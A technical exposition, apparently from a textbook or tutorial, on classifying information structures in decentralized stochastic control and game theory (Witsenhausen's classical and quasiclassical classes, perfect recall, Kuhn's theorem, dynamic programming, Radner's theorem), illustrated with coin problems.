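Versions 2, 3 and 4 of the coin problem have a fixed order of decisions, but they differ in what later decision makers know about earlier ones. In version 3, C knows everything that A and B observed and did. In version 4, B sees A's decision but not the coin on which A based it, so B has to guess what the decision means. Witsenhausen's remaining classes separate such cases by comparing the decision makers' information fields.

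### The definitions

Decision maker k *knows what j observed* if J_j ⊂ J_k. In a finite problem, this means that every cell of k lies inside a cell of j, so k can work out j's observation from k's own. Mahajan and Yüksel stress that k must be able to do this without knowing anybody's policy.

Some of the definitions also involve decisions. Let D_j be the field of events that concern only j's decision. The smallest field that contains both J_j and D_j, written J_j ∨ D_j, represents everything that j knew and did.

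A sequential system is *classical* if at least one of its possible orders k₁, …, k_N satisfies

J_(k₁) ⊂ J_(k₂) ⊂ … ⊂ J_(k_N).

It is *strictly classical* if, in some possible order, each decision maker also knows the earlier decisions:

J_(k_i) ∨ D_(k_i) ⊂ J_(k_(i+1)) for i = 1, …, N − 1.

A sequential system is *quasiclassical*, or *partially nested*, if

J_j ⊂ J_k whenever j is a predecessor of k.

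It is *strictly quasiclassical* if

J_j ∨ D_j ⊂ J_k whenever j is a predecessor of k.

A system that is neither classical nor quasiclassical is *nonclassical*. The term covers every system without a fixed order, although Mahajan and colleagues use it only for sequential systems.

The classical condition applies to every pair of decision makers, while the quasiclassical condition applies only to pairs in which one can affect what the other observes. In a quasiclassical system, two decision makers who cannot affect each other's observations may therefore know entirely different things.

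Mahajan and Yüksel's definition of quasiclassical also covers indirect influence, where i affects what j observes and j affects what k observes. This adds no requirement, because J_i ⊂ J_j and J_j ⊂ J_k imply J_i ⊂ J_k. In a quasiclassical system, i is also a direct predecessor of k, because some event in J_j depends on i's decision and J_k contains that event.

### The containment test

*Dual Effect for Multi-Agent Stochastic Input-Output Systems* expresses the quasiclassical condition using the precedence relation and what it calls the memory-communication relation. The memory-communication relation contains the pair (j, k) if k knows what j observed. A sequential system is quasiclassical if every pair in the precedence relation is also in the memory-communication relation.

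The test therefore has three steps.

1. Draw the precedence graph.
2. List the pairs (j, k) for which J_j ⊂ J_k.
3. Check that every arrow j → k in the graph appears in this list.

| Version | Arrows | Who knows what another observed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A and B know what C observed | quasiclassical |
| 2 | A → C | C knows what A observed | quasiclassical |
| 3 | A → C, B → C | B knows what A observed; C knows what A and B observed | classical |
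| 4 | A → B | nobody | nonclassical |
| 5 | A → B, B → A | A and B know what C observed | nonclassical |
| 6 | A → B, B → A | A and B know what C observed | nonclassical |

In versions 1, 5 and 6, C observes nothing, so everyone trivially knows what C observed. Version 2 is quasiclassical because its only arrow leads from A to C, and C sees coin X. It is not classical in any order, because A and B see different coins and neither knows what the other saw.

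Version 3 is classical in the order A–B–C but not strictly classical, because B does not observe a. The only other possible order, B–A–C, also fails, since A knows neither Y nor b.

Version 4 is nonclassical because B sees a but not X. If A copies X, B can infer the coin's outcome from A's decision, but that inference depends on A's policy. The information field J_B is defined over all configurations, including those with X = 1 and a = 0, so the version remains nonclassical whatever A does.

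The comparison must also allow the decisions to vary. Suppose that A sees the coin X, and B's display shows 0 if a = X and 1 otherwise. If a were fixed, the display would reveal the coin, since it would show X when a = 0 and the opposite of X when a = 1. But B does not know a, and if A copies X, the display always shows 0 and B learns nothing. *Dual Effect for Multi-Agent Stochastic Input-Output Systems* gives a numerical example in which a reading of u − ω reveals ω for each fixed u, but is always zero under the policy u = ω. In the coin example, B's field has two cells, "a = X" and "a ≠ X", and each contains configurations with both values of X, so the system is nonclassical.

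### Trying every order

Showing that a system is not classical requires ruling out every possible order of its decision makers. There may be a great many orders when there are many decision makers, but a simple fact makes it unnecessary to check each one.

If j is a predecessor of k, then J_k cannot be contained in J_j. Some event in J_k depends on j's decision. If J_j also contained that event, j's information would depend on j's own decision, and the intrinsic model excludes such self-information.

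Suppose that for any two decision makers, one knows what the other observed. Then every arrow leads from a smaller information field to a strictly larger one, so listing the decision makers from the smallest field to the largest gives a possible order, and the system is classical in that order. Conversely, the fields of a classical system are comparable by definition. In a finite problem, the analyst can check comparability by sorting the decision makers by their number of cells and comparing neighbours. In version 3, the fields have 2, 4 and 16 cells, and each contains the one before. In version 2, they have 2, 2 and 4 cells, and the comparison fails because A and B have different fields with 2 cells each.

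The same fact simplifies the test for quasiclassical systems. If every arrow j → k satisfies J_j ⊂ J_k, the fields grow strictly along each arrow. The graph therefore has no cycle, because a cycle would make a field strictly larger than itself. A system that passes the containment test thus has a fixed order, and the analyst need not look for one separately.

The example of the woman who sees coin X, chooses a and later chooses c shows why the order of decisions matters. If she is the only decision maker, the system's class depends on what she remembers when she chooses c.

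| What she remembers | Cells for the second decision | Class |
|---|---|---|
| the coin and her first decision | 4 | strictly classical |
| only the coin | 2 | classical |
| only her first decision | 2 | nonclassical |
| nothing | 1 | classical |

The system in the last row is classical, even though a person who has forgotten everything hardly resembles a centralised controller. Neither observation depends on a decision, so the decisions can be listed in either order. If the second decision is listed first, the person making the other one knows all earlier observations, because there are none. An analyst who tried only chronological order would conclude that the system is quasiclassical but not classical.

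This ambiguity cannot arise in a strictly classical system, because each decision maker observes the previous one's decision. The previous decision maker is therefore a predecessor, and only one order is possible.

### The chain of classes

The classes form a chain, from the most restrictive to the least:

strictly classical ⇒ classical ⇒ quasiclassical ⇒ sequential ⇒ causal ⇒ solvable.

A strictly classical system is classical because J_(k_i) is contained in J_(k_i) ∨ D_(k_i). A classical system is quasiclassical because any predecessor j of k comes before k in an order in which the fields grow, so J_j ⊂ J_k. A quasiclassical system is sequential by definition. The last two implications follow from the definition of causality and Witsenhausen's 1971 theorem.

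None of these implications can be reversed, as the following examples show.

| System | Has this property | Lacks this property |
|---|---|---|
| version 3 | classical | strictly classical |
| version 2 | quasiclassical | classical |
| version 4 | sequential | quasiclassical |
| version 5 | causal | sequential |
| the three-way cycle | solvable | causal |

Version 6 has none of the six properties.

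A monic system is strictly classical, since it has only one decision maker and there is nobody to compare with. A static team has no arrows, so it passes the containment test and is strictly quasiclassical. It is classical only if its fields are comparable. For example, the team is classical if A sees X and B sees both coins, but the static team in version 1 is not. A static team with two or more members is never strictly classical, because one member would have to observe another's decision.

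Every strictly classical system is strictly quasiclassical, and every strictly quasiclassical system is quasiclassical. But a strictly quasiclassical system need not be classical, as version 2 shows, and a classical system need not be strictly quasiclassical. Suppose that A sees X, and B sees X and the product X·a. B knows what A observed, so the system is classical. When X = 0, however, the product is 0 whatever A chose, so B does not know A's decision. Since that decision can affect what B observes, the system is not strictly quasiclassical.

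### Measurements shared between control stations

Engineers often describe a system by the data its control stations share. Mahajan and colleagues list several such sharing patterns for stations that act on the same evolving state, and we can classify them with the containment test. Suppose two stations each take a measurement and then make a decision at every time t, and each decision affects both stations' next measurements. Each station at each time counts as one decision maker.

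| What a station has at time t | Class |
|---|---|
| both stations' measurements up to t and decisions up to t − 1 | classical |
| both stations' measurements up to t | classical |
| its own measurement at t, and both stations' measurements and decisions up to t − 1 | quasiclassical |
| its own measurements up to t, and both stations' decisions up to t − 1 | nonclassical |
| only its own measurements up to t and decisions up to t − 1 | nonclassical |

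Even the first pattern is not strictly classical. The two stations have the same data at time t, but neither sees the other's current decision, so whichever is listed second does not know the first one's decision. The pattern is still strictly quasiclassical, because decisions at time t affect only later measurements.

In the third pattern, the stations exchange data with a delay of one step. They know different things at time t because each has its own new measurement. By the time one station's decision affects the other's measurement, the other station has received the data used to make that decision, so the pattern is quasiclassical. With a delay of two steps, the decision affects the measurement before the data arrive, and the system becomes nonclassical. If the decision also took two steps to affect the other station's measurement, the system would be quasiclassical.

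The fourth pattern shows that sharing decisions without the measurements behind them is not enough to make a system quasiclassical, and can even make a quasiclassical system nonclassical. If A sees X and B sees Y, the pair is a static team and therefore quasiclassical. If B also sees A's decision a, the pair can do at least as well as before, because B can ignore the extra observation. But A is now a predecessor of B, and B does not know X, so the system is nonclassical. Letting B see X as well makes it quasiclassical again.

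### Why the strict forms often make no difference

In version 3, B does not see A's decision. Showing it to B would double B's cells from 4 to 8 and raise B's number of policies from 16 to 256. The team would gain nothing, however. Suppose that A follows the policy γ_A and B would like to follow a rule g(X, Y, a). B already knows X, so B can use

g(X, Y, γ_A(X))

instead, which gives the same decision in every state of nature.

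Mahajan and Yüksel use the term *strict expansion* for the system formed by adding decisions to what each decision maker knows. The added decisions are all earlier ones if the system is classical, and those of everyone who can influence that decision maker if it is quasiclassical. In both cases, repeated substitution turns any policy profile for the expansion into one for the original system that produces the same outcome.

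This substitution is impossible in version 4 because B lacks the observation behind A's decision. The system still has a *quasiclassical expansion*, which gives each decision maker the observations and decisions of everyone who can influence it, directly or indirectly. In version 4, B then sees X as well as a. Any strategy available in the original system is also available in the expansion, so the expansion's lowest expected cost is a lower bound for the original's.

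The bound may be too low to reach. In the earlier example, the penalty was 1 if B named the wrong face of X and 1/4 whenever A chose 1, and the lowest expected penalty was 1/8. In the expansion, A can always choose 0 while B reads the coin, so the expected penalty is 0. The difference of 1/8 arises because A has to communicate through a penalised decision in the original problem.

The substitution in version 3 also requires A's decision to be a fixed function of what A observes. If A tosses a private coin to decide, B cannot calculate a from X. The strict forms therefore matter when decision makers randomise, as they often do in games.

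### Perfect recall

A player in a game has *perfect recall* if, at each of her decisions, she remembers everything she knew and did at her earlier ones. When the order of decisions is fixed, this is the strictly classical condition applied only to her own decision makers. If one player makes all the decisions in a sequential system, she has perfect recall in some possible order exactly when the system is strictly classical. The woman who decides twice has perfect recall only in the first row of her table.

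When there are several players, each may have perfect recall even though the system is nonclassical. If A, B and C in version 4 are three different players, each makes only one decision and so has nothing to forget. Don Juan also has perfect recall, since when he decides on the second call he knows whom he called first.

Heymann and colleagues define perfect recall without assuming a fixed order. They again use an ordering function φ, but here it orders only the player's own decision makers. For a list s = (s₁, …, s_k) of these, H_s is again the set of configurations whose order begins with s. The player has perfect recall if, for some φ and every such list with at least two members,

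E ∩ H_s ∈ J_(s_k) for every event E in J_(s₁) ∨ D_(s₁) ∨ … ∨ J_(s_(k−1)) ∨ D_(s_(k−1)).

Thus s_k knows everything that the player previously knew and did. Setting E = H shows that s_k also knows which of the player's decision makers have already acted and in what order, knowledge that the absent-minded driver lacks.

Perfect recall does not require a fixed order of decisions. Suppose the same player makes decisions A and B in version 5. Whichever comes second, she sees both the coin and her earlier decision when she makes it. She therefore has perfect recall, although the system is not sequential.

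Heymann and colleagues prove that in any solvable system, if a player has perfect recall with a given ordering function, that function also satisfies a partial form of causality. What the player observes at each decision may depend on her earlier decisions and on other players, but not on her later decisions. The argument relies on the absence of self-information, as does the argument that comparable fields always give a fixed order.

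### Randomising over plans or at each decision

A player can randomise in two ways. With a *mixed strategy*, she draws a complete plan at random before play begins and then follows it. With a *behavioural strategy*, she makes an independent random draw at each decision. Kuhn's theorem shows that a player with perfect recall can achieve as much with a behavioural strategy as with a mixed one.

The simplest example of the difference involves no randomness from nature. A player makes two decisions, a and b, each 0 or 1. She wants them to be equal, but also wants each value to occur half the time. She can achieve this with a mixed strategy that selects the plan "0, 0" or "1, 1" with equal probability. If she does not remember a when she chooses b, no behavioural strategy gives this result. Suppose she chooses 1 with probability p at the first decision and q at the second. She would need pq =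 1/2 and (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2, which together imply p + q = 1, but then pq is at most 1/4. If she remembers a, she can toss a coin to choose a and then set b equal to a.

Forgetting an observation can have the same effect as forgetting a decision. In version 4, let one player make both A's and B's decisions, and let an opponent watch a. The player wants b to match coin X without revealing X to the opponent. She can draw one of two plans with equal probability:

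- choose a = X, and later choose b = a;
- choose a = 1 − X, and later choose b = 1 − a.

In both plans b = X. The opponent does not know which plan she drew, so a reveals nothing about X. The plan works as a secret code that she shares with her later self.

With a behavioural strategy, she has no such code. At the second decision she sees only a, as the opponent does. If the opponent can learn nothing about X from a, neither can she, and b matches X only half the time. If she also remembered X, she would have perfect recall and could toss a coin to choose a, then set b = X.

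Randomisation does not help a team whose members share one expected cost and face no opponent. The expected cost of a mixed strategy is an average of the expected costs of its plans, so at least one plan has an expected cost no higher than that average. Kuhn's theorem is therefore mainly useful in games, where a player may want to be unpredictable.

### Kuhn's theorem without a game tree

According to De Lara (2024), Kuhn proved the theorem for finite game trees in 1953, Robert Aumann extended it to infinite sets of actions in 1964, and Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier later proved a version for games in product form. In their version, each of a player's decision makers has a random number drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1]. Each decision maker may use all of the player's random numbers under a mixed strategy, but only its own under a behavioural strategy.

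The theorem of Heymann and colleagues concerns a player with perfect recall who makes a finite number of decisions. For any mixed strategy of hers, any mixed strategies of the other players and any probabilities for the states of nature, she has a behavioural strategy that gives the same probability distribution over configurations. The system must be solvable and meet technical measurability conditions, which finite games always satisfy.

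To construct the behavioural strategy, one calculates how the mixed strategy would behave at each decision. If decision maker k observes z, it chooses u with probability

P(u_k = u | k observes z),

calculated as if the player were following the mixed strategy. The proof replaces the mixed strategy by these separate random choices one decision at a time. Perfect recall is what keeps the distribution unchanged at each replacement, because z then includes everything that the player saw and did before, and so all that her own past reveals about which plan she drew.

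The same calculation gives the wrong result for the secret code. Under the mixed strategy, b = 1 has probability 1/2 whether a is 0 or 1. Under the constructed behavioural strategy, the player would therefore toss a fair coin for a and another for b, and b would match X only half the time. The player observes only a, but would also need to know X to identify the plan.

Heymann and colleagues also prove a converse for a player whose decisions satisfy the partial form of causality. Suppose two configurations have the same order up to one of her decisions and look identical to her at that decision, but differ in something she previously observed or did. Then there are probabilities for the states of nature, strategies for the other players and a mixed strategy for her that no behavioural strategy can match. In finite games, this condition holds exactly when perfect recall fails for the given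 ordering function.

Aumann's theorem applies when a player can make countably many decisions in an order fixed in advance. The product-form theorem is limited to finitely many decisions, but their order may vary, so it covers the player who makes both A's and B's decisions in version 5.

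## Ways the classification goes wrong

An analyst can classify a system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, because authors define the classes differently and a system's class does not depend on probabilities, costs or conflicting aims. A small mistake in testing containment can also produce a plausible but false label.

### Different definitions of the same word

In 1968, Witsenhausen called an information pattern classical if everyone acting at the same time has the same data and nobody loses data later. His 1975 definition requires only an order in which each information field contains the one before it. Mahajan and colleagues use the later definition in their 2012 tutorial. Gupta and Murray's *Lecture Summary* and Malikopoulos's *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) use the earlier one.

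Suppose A sees only coin X while, at the same moment, B sees both coins. The system is classical under the tutorial's definition, because A's field lies inside B's, but not under Gupta and Murray's, because A and B act at the same time on different data.

The difference matters when a theorem proved under one definition is applied under another. Gupta and Murray state that any problem with a classical pattern is equivalent to one with a single controller, which is true under their definition because one person with the shared data could make all the decisions. If A and B must each name the face of Y, and each wrong answer costs 1, the lowest expected cost is 1/2, because A does not see Y and is wrong half the time. An analyst who took the definition from the tutorial and the theorem from the lecture notes might replace the pair with one controller who sees both coins, and would then predict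 a cost of 0. The pair is equivalent to one person who decides twice and sees Y only after the first decision.

"Strictly classical" has two meanings as well. In the lecture notes it means only one controller, who forgets no data, whereas in Witsenhausen's classes it means each decision maker also knows the earlier decisions. The table applies both sets of definitions to three small systems.

| System | Witsenhausen's 1975 classes | Lecture notes |
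|---|---|---|
| A sees X; at the same time B sees X and Y | classical | not classical |
| one woman decides twice and remembers the coin but not her first decision | classical, not strictly | strictly classical |
| one woman sees the coin, decides, forgets everything and decides again | classical, with the second decision listed first | not classical |

The terms for the intermediate class vary even more. Yüksel, in *Stochastic Nestedness and Information Analysis of Tractability in Decentralized Control*, calls a structure quasi-classical whenever a dynamic programme with a fixed amount of work per time step can solve the problem. An analyst cannot use that definition to choose a method, because applying it requires having already found one. Malikopoulos describes partial nesting loosely, as an overlap in what the members know. If A sees both coins and B sees Y and A's decision, their information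 overlaps, but the system fails the containment test because B does not know X. Mahajan and Yüksel divide all structures into classical and nonclassical, and their nonclassical class includes partially nested structures such as version 2 of the coin problem.

Witsenhausen calls a system a "team" when its observations are static, but elsewhere the word usually means that the decision makers have a common objective. Mahajan and colleagues, Malikopoulos, and Nayyar and Teneketzis all use it in this second sense, even though Nayyar and Teneketzis work with Witsenhausen's model. Version 1 played between opponents is therefore a team only in Witsenhausen's sense, because the players have no common objective. Version 2 with a common objective is a team only in the second sense, because its observations are not static.

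Confusing static and dynamic problems can lead an analyst to apply Radner's theorem, which concerns static problems, to a dynamic one such as Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample. The safest practice is to write the information containments that a class requires beside its name, and to check them against the definition in the work that proves the theorem.

### Testing with fixed decisions

In the example from *Dual Effect for Multi-Agent Stochastic Input-Output Systems*, the first decision maker sees ω and the second sees u − ω. An analyst who holds the decisions fixed when running the containment test will wrongly pass this example.

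Let ω be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let the first decision maker choose u from the same three values.

| First policy | Reading if ω = 0 | Reading if ω = 1 | Reading if ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| always 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| always 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| u = ω | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second decision maker can recover ω under each of the three constant policies, but not under u = ω. Of the first decision maker's 27 possible policies, 14 give a different reading for each of the three values of ω.

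The system fails the full test because the configurations with (ω, u) equal to (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) all give the reading 0, but the first decision maker can tell them apart. The system is therefore nonclassical.

Suppose the cost is 1/4 for each unit of distance between u and ω, plus 1 if the second decision maker fails to name ω. An analyst who mistakenly believes that the reading always reveals ω will choose u = ω and predict a cost of 0. But the second decision maker then has to guess and is wrong two times out of three, so the expected cost is 2/3. The best policy is "always 1", which keeps the readings distinct and has an expected cost of 1/6. When a design performs far worse than the analysis predicted, it is worth checking whether one of its policies has erased information in this way.

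Ho and Chu avoid the mistake by requiring the containment to hold under every policy profile, rather than for every fixed decision. Their condition can still be weaker than containment over all configurations. Suppose A sees nothing, B sees X, and C sees B's decision and whether A's decision a equals X. Every policy for A fixes a, so C can work out X once the policies are known. The system therefore meets Ho and Chu's condition, but it fails the containment test because C's observation alone does not reveal X.

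This disagreement is harmless when all decision makers have the same cost function. C can calculate a from A's policy, so letting C see a as well gives the team no advantage, and the system then passes the containment test. Adding u in the same way would change the u − ω problem, because a second decision maker who saw both u and u − ω would always know ω, even under the policy u = ω. An analyst can add a decision to someone's data without changing what the team can achieve only if that person already knows what the decision was based on.

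### Missing data that make no difference

In version 4, A sees the coin X and B sees only A's decision. The system is nonclassical whatever the costs are. B's inability to see X matters if B has to name the face of X, but not if B only has to match A's decision. It also doesn't matter if X has two heads, because B then knows how it lands.

Mahajan and Yüksel give a larger example of two systems in the same class that behave quite differently. In both, the controller of a changing system sees only the current measurement and does not remember earlier ones, which makes the systems nonclassical. In the first, the measurement shows the state exactly and the disturbances are independent over time, so the controller does not need earlier measurements and the problem is an ordinary centralised one. In the second, the measurement is noisy, and earlier measurements would help the controller estimate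 the state.

Whether forgetting does harm depends on whether the inflows are independent, as well as on how accurate the gauge is. With an exact gauge on the water tank from earlier, forgetting does no harm if the inflows are independent. If one large inflow tends to follow another, the previous level and decision become useful, because together with the current level they reveal the last inflow, even though the information fields are the same in both cases.

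Mahajan and Yüksel therefore define wider classes that depend on the probabilities and the cost, and mark them with the letter P. Number the decision makers in order, and let y_n and u_n be the observation and decision of decision maker n. Let Q_n be the sum of the cost terms that matter for n's decision. A system is *P-classical* if, for every n and every policy profile,

E[Q_n | y_n, u_n] = E[Q_n | y₁, …, y_n, u₁, …, u_n].

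Knowing the earlier observations and decisions would not improve n's prediction of the relevant cost. A system is *P-quasiclassical* if n's prediction would not improve from also knowing only the observations and decisions of those who can influence what n observes.

One example of a P-quasiclassical system has six decision makers and seven random numbers, ω₀ to ω₆. Decision makers 1, 3 and 5 form a chain.

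- Decision maker 1 observes ω₀ + ω₁ + ω₃ + ω₅.
- Decision maker 3 observes ω₀ + ω₃ + ω₅ and u₁.
- Decision maker 5 observes ω₀ + ω₅, u₁ and u₃.

The other three form a similar chain with ω₂, ω₄ and ω₆ as the noise. The cost is quadratic in the six decisions and also contains the product of each decision with ω₀.

Decision maker 3 cannot recover the first observation, because it also contains ω₁, so the system is not quasiclassical. But if the seven numbers are independent, the first observation is a noisier version of that decision maker's own measurement, and it would give decision maker 3 no further information about ω₀ or about what the others will do. The same applies to decision maker 5, whose measurement is less noisy than either predecessor's.

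Changing the probabilities can destroy this property without changing the sensors or the ordinary class. If ω₁ always equals −(ω₃ + ω₅), decision maker 1 observes ω₀ exactly, and the missing observation is better than decision maker 3's own.

Mahajan and Yüksel's paper includes in Q_n only the cost terms that contain n's own decision. Their slides, *Measure and cost dependent properties of information structures* (2010), also include terms that contain the decision of anyone whom n can influence. The following coin problem shows why the slides' definition is the one to use.

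Suppose A sees X and B sees nothing. C sees X and B's decision b, and also sees Y if b = X. The only cost is a penalty of 1 if C names the wrong face of Y. No cost term contains b, so by the paper's definition B lacks no relevant information. Neither does C, so the system counts as P-classical. But B matches X only half the time, and C has to guess Y the other half, so the expected cost is 1/4. If B could see X, the cost would be 0. The slides' definition counts C's penalty in B's Q, so it correctly excludes this system.

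With that correction, a P-classical system can achieve the same lowest expected cost as its *classical expansion*, in which each decision maker also receives all earlier observations and decisions. Designers can therefore reduce communication by sending only the data that would change someone's prediction of the cost. Under Yüksel's stochastic nestedness, the forerunner of these classes, a decision maker could already do without another's noisier measurement, provided that the decisions were still shared.

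This test is harder to apply because the equality must hold for every policy profile, and the analyst has to check it again whenever the probabilities or the costs change. In practice, the analyst can assign the ordinary class first and then examine only the missing data that made the system fail.

### Counting people instead of memories

The containment test compares what is known at each decision, regardless of who makes it, so it is a mistake to call a system classical because it has one controller or nonclassical because it has several. In Ho and Chu's diagrams, a dotted line shows that a later decision maker has an earlier one's data, whether the same person remembers them or somebody passed them on.

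The earlier signalling problem shows that the two cases are equivalent. The first decision maker sees X and incurs a loss of 1/4 for choosing 1, and the second incurs a loss of 1 for naming the wrong face of X.

| Who decides | Data at the second decision | Class | Lowest expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| one person | X and the first decision | strictly classical | 0 |
| one person | only the first decision | nonclassical | 1/8 |
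| two people | X and the first decision | strictly classical | 0 |
| two people | only the first decision | nonclassical | 1/8 |

A person who forgets what she observed has to use her first decision to pass that information to her later self, even though the decision is penalised, just as two people would have to use it to communicate. Witsenhausen therefore attributed the optimality of linear laws to a single station "which has perfect memory", rather than to having a single station alone.

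A system with several decision makers can be nonclassical even if each of them remembers everything it has observed. Of the control stations compared earlier, the pair that remembered everything but shared nothing was nonclassical, while the pair that shared every measurement immediately was classical.

An engineer who expects a single controller to be easy to design should check what its software keeps between decisions. If the software overwrites old measurements, the engineer can store them, store a summary that is sufficient for the cost, or treat the problem as nonclassical.

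### Adding known decisions when aims conflict

In version 3, showing A's decision to B does not help a team, because B can already calculate it from the agreed policy. This argument does not apply to games, where each player may depart from the policy that the others expect.

The usual solution of a game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a policy profile in which no player can lower their expected cost by changing only their own policy. Suppose A and B in version 3 have these costs, whatever the coins show.

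| Decisions | A's cost | B's cost |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 3 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | 0 |

If B does not see a, A does better by choosing 1 whatever B chooses. B wants to match A, so both choose 1 in the only equilibrium, and A's loss is 2.

If B sees a, there is also an equilibrium in which A chooses 0 and B copies A. A's loss is then only 1, and it would be 2 if A switched to 1, because B would switch too. The old outcome remains possible if B's policy is to choose 1 regardless of a.

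Substitution preserves the outcome of a profile but can stop it from being an equilibrium. Suppose B's policy is "copy A". Because B expects A to choose 0, substitution turns this policy into "always choose 0". The two policies lead to the same decisions as long as A chooses 0. But if B always chooses 0, A can switch to 1 without penalty, so the profile is no longer an equilibrium.

Redundant data can even produce infinitely many equilibria. Başar (2026), in *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory*, returns to an example that he published in 1974. Player U acts twice and player V once, starting from a known position x₀:

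x₁ = x₀ + u₀ + v₀,

x₂ = x₁ + u₁.

In the simplest case, U's cost is x₂² + u₁² + u₀² and V's is x₂² + v₀². U remembers x₀ and also sees x₁ before choosing u₁. If both players keep to their policies, x₁ tells U nothing new, since U can predict it. Let m be the predicted value, and suppose that U adopts the rule

u₁ = −x₁/2 + q(x₁ − m).

The last term is zero when the prediction is correct. Each non-negative q gives a different equilibrium, and the table shows two of them for x₀ = 7.

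| q | u₀ | v₀ | x₁ | u₁ | x₂ | U's cost | V's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 7/2 | −1 | −4 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 17 |

In the second equilibrium, the last term works as a threat. If V chose −3 instead of −4, x₁ would be 3, U's rule would raise x₂ to 5, and V's cost would rise from 17 to 34. Carrying out the threat would also raise U's cost to 30, but in equilibrium U never has to. Başar points out that a leader who can commit to a rule in advance can use this freedom to reduce its own cost.

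He removes the extra equilibria by adding a small random disturbance to each step, independent over time and able to take any value. The position x₁ then differs from its predicted value by chance, so U would have to carry out the costly threat even when V had done nothing unexpected. Only the equilibrium with q = 0 survives as the disturbance shrinks to zero. An analyst who finds several equilibria in a problem without noise can add noise in the same way to see which depend on redundant data.

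More information can do harm even in games where no player's decision affects what any player observes, as *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) shows with an example. The extra information changes how the opponents play as well as what each player can do.

Sanjari, Başar and Yüksel (2021), in *Isomorphism Properties of Optimality and Equilibrium Solutions under Equivalent Information Structure Transformations*, prove that two information structures can be equivalent as σ-fields but have different Nash equilibria. They therefore treat the sharing of decisions as a separate case, and find that weaker conditions suffice for the equilibria to match in common-cost problems and zero-sum games. In any other game, the analyst should leave each player's data unchanged, including any decisions the player could calculate.

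## Solving classical and quasiclassical problems

When measurements are real numbers, there are infinitely many policy profiles, so an analyst cannot compare them one by one. For a common-cost problem in a classical system, the analyst can instead optimise one decision at a time, starting with the last. If the system is quasiclassical, the analyst can often convert the problem into a static team and then look for a profile that no decision maker can improve by changing only their own policy.

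### Working backwards through a classical system

Suppose X is a fair coin. A second coin, Y, is also fair if X lands heads, but has two heads if X lands tails. A sees X. B has to say how Y lands, and a wrong answer costs 1. Before B answers, A can pay 1/3 to let B see Y. B sees X, knows whether A paid, and sees Y if A did. B therefore knows everything A observed and did, so the system is strictly classical.

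*Dynamic programming* starts with the last decision. The analyst finds B's best decision in every situation B could face and then uses the resulting costs to choose A's decision.

| X | Does A pay? | B's best answer | Chance of an error | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | no | either | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| heads | yes | the face B sees | 0 | 1/3 |
| tails | no | heads | 0 | 0 |
| tails | yes | heads | 0 | 1/3 |

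A should pay only when X lands heads, and the lowest expected cost is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. A has two cells and B has five, so there are 4 × 32 = 128 policy profiles. The backward calculation needs only seven comparisons, one for each cell.

For N decision makers, let i_k be everything that decision maker k knows, including the earlier observations and decisions. The calculation is

V_N(i_N) = min over u_N of E[c | i_N, u_N],

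V_k(i_k) = min over u_k of E[V_(k+1)(i_(k+1)) | i_k, u_k] for k = N − 1, …, 1.

V_k(i_k) is the lowest expected cost that the team can still achieve when k knows i_k. If the system is classical but not strictly classical, the analyst can add the earlier decisions to everyone's data, solve the problem, and then remove those decisions by substitution. The minima always exist in a finite problem, but infinite sets require further conditions, such as compactness and continuity.

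The calculation relies on growing information in two ways. First, the last decision maker knows the earlier decisions and the observations behind them. Knowing the earlier policies would add nothing to its information about the state of nature, so its best decision given that information does not depend on them. Second, an earlier decision maker can choose its best decision for each observation separately. A can do this for heads and tails because B also knows how X landed and can respond differently to each.

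Both steps fail if B cannot see X, because the chance that B's best answer is wrong when A does not pay then depends on A's policy. It is 0 if A pays only on heads, 1/4 if A never pays, and 1/2 if A pays only on tails. The analyst needs to know the cost of not paying to choose A's decision, but that cost depends on the policy being chosen.

Even in a classical system, the data grow with every decision. Engineers shorten the calculation by replacing the history with a summary. If the water tank has an exact gauge, independent inflows and costs that add up over time, the current level is a sufficient summary. With an inaccurate gauge, the controller needs the probability distribution of the level given all the data. In the linear problem with Gaussian noise, Ho and Chu note that this distribution reduces to a mean and a covariance, which the Kalman–Bucy filter updates after each measurement.

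### Profiles that nobody can improve alone

In a static team whose members have different information, there may be no last decision maker who knows everything the others know. The analyst can instead look for a policy profile that is *person-by-person optimal*, meaning that no decision maker can lower the expected cost by changing only its own policy. In a common-cost problem, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium.

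Every optimal profile has this property, but so do some suboptimal ones. In the coin problem, suppose A always pays, and B answers "tails" whenever it has not seen Y. B never makes a mistake, because A always pays. If A stopped paying, the expected cost would be 1/2 when X lands heads and 1 when X lands tails, so A cannot gain either. The profile costs 1/3, twice the optimum. Dynamic programming rules out this profile by optimising B's answer even in situations that never arise under A's policy.

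Radner's theorem of 1962 gives conditions under which this cannot happen in a static team. Yüksel and Saldi (2017), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions*, present a version with weaker technical conditions, due to Krainak, Speyer and Marcus. It assumes that:

- the decisions are real numbers or vectors, with no limits on their values;
- for each state of nature, the cost is convex and continuously differentiable in all the decisions together;
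- the expected cost has a lower bound, and the profile in question has a finite expected cost;
- certain expectations involving the derivatives of the cost are finite.

Convexity means that the cost of a weighted average of two sets of decisions is never more than the same weighted average of their costs. A profile γ is *stationary* if, for every decision maker k and almost every observation y_k,

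∂/∂u_k E[c | y_k, u_k] = 0 at u_k = γ_k(y_k),

with everyone else's policy held fixed. Under the four assumptions, every stationary profile is optimal. If the cost is strictly convex, the optimal profile is also unique. A person-by-person optimal profile is stationary whenever these derivatives exist, so it is optimal too.

To see why, suppose that a profile β has a lower expected cost than γ, and that we move from γ towards β in a straight line by averaging their policies. Observations in a static team do not depend on the policies, so the expected cost is convex along this line and must fall from the start. Its initial slope is the sum of the slopes obtained by changing one policy at a time, so at least one of those slopes is negative. The corresponding decision maker could then improve γ by changing only their own policy.

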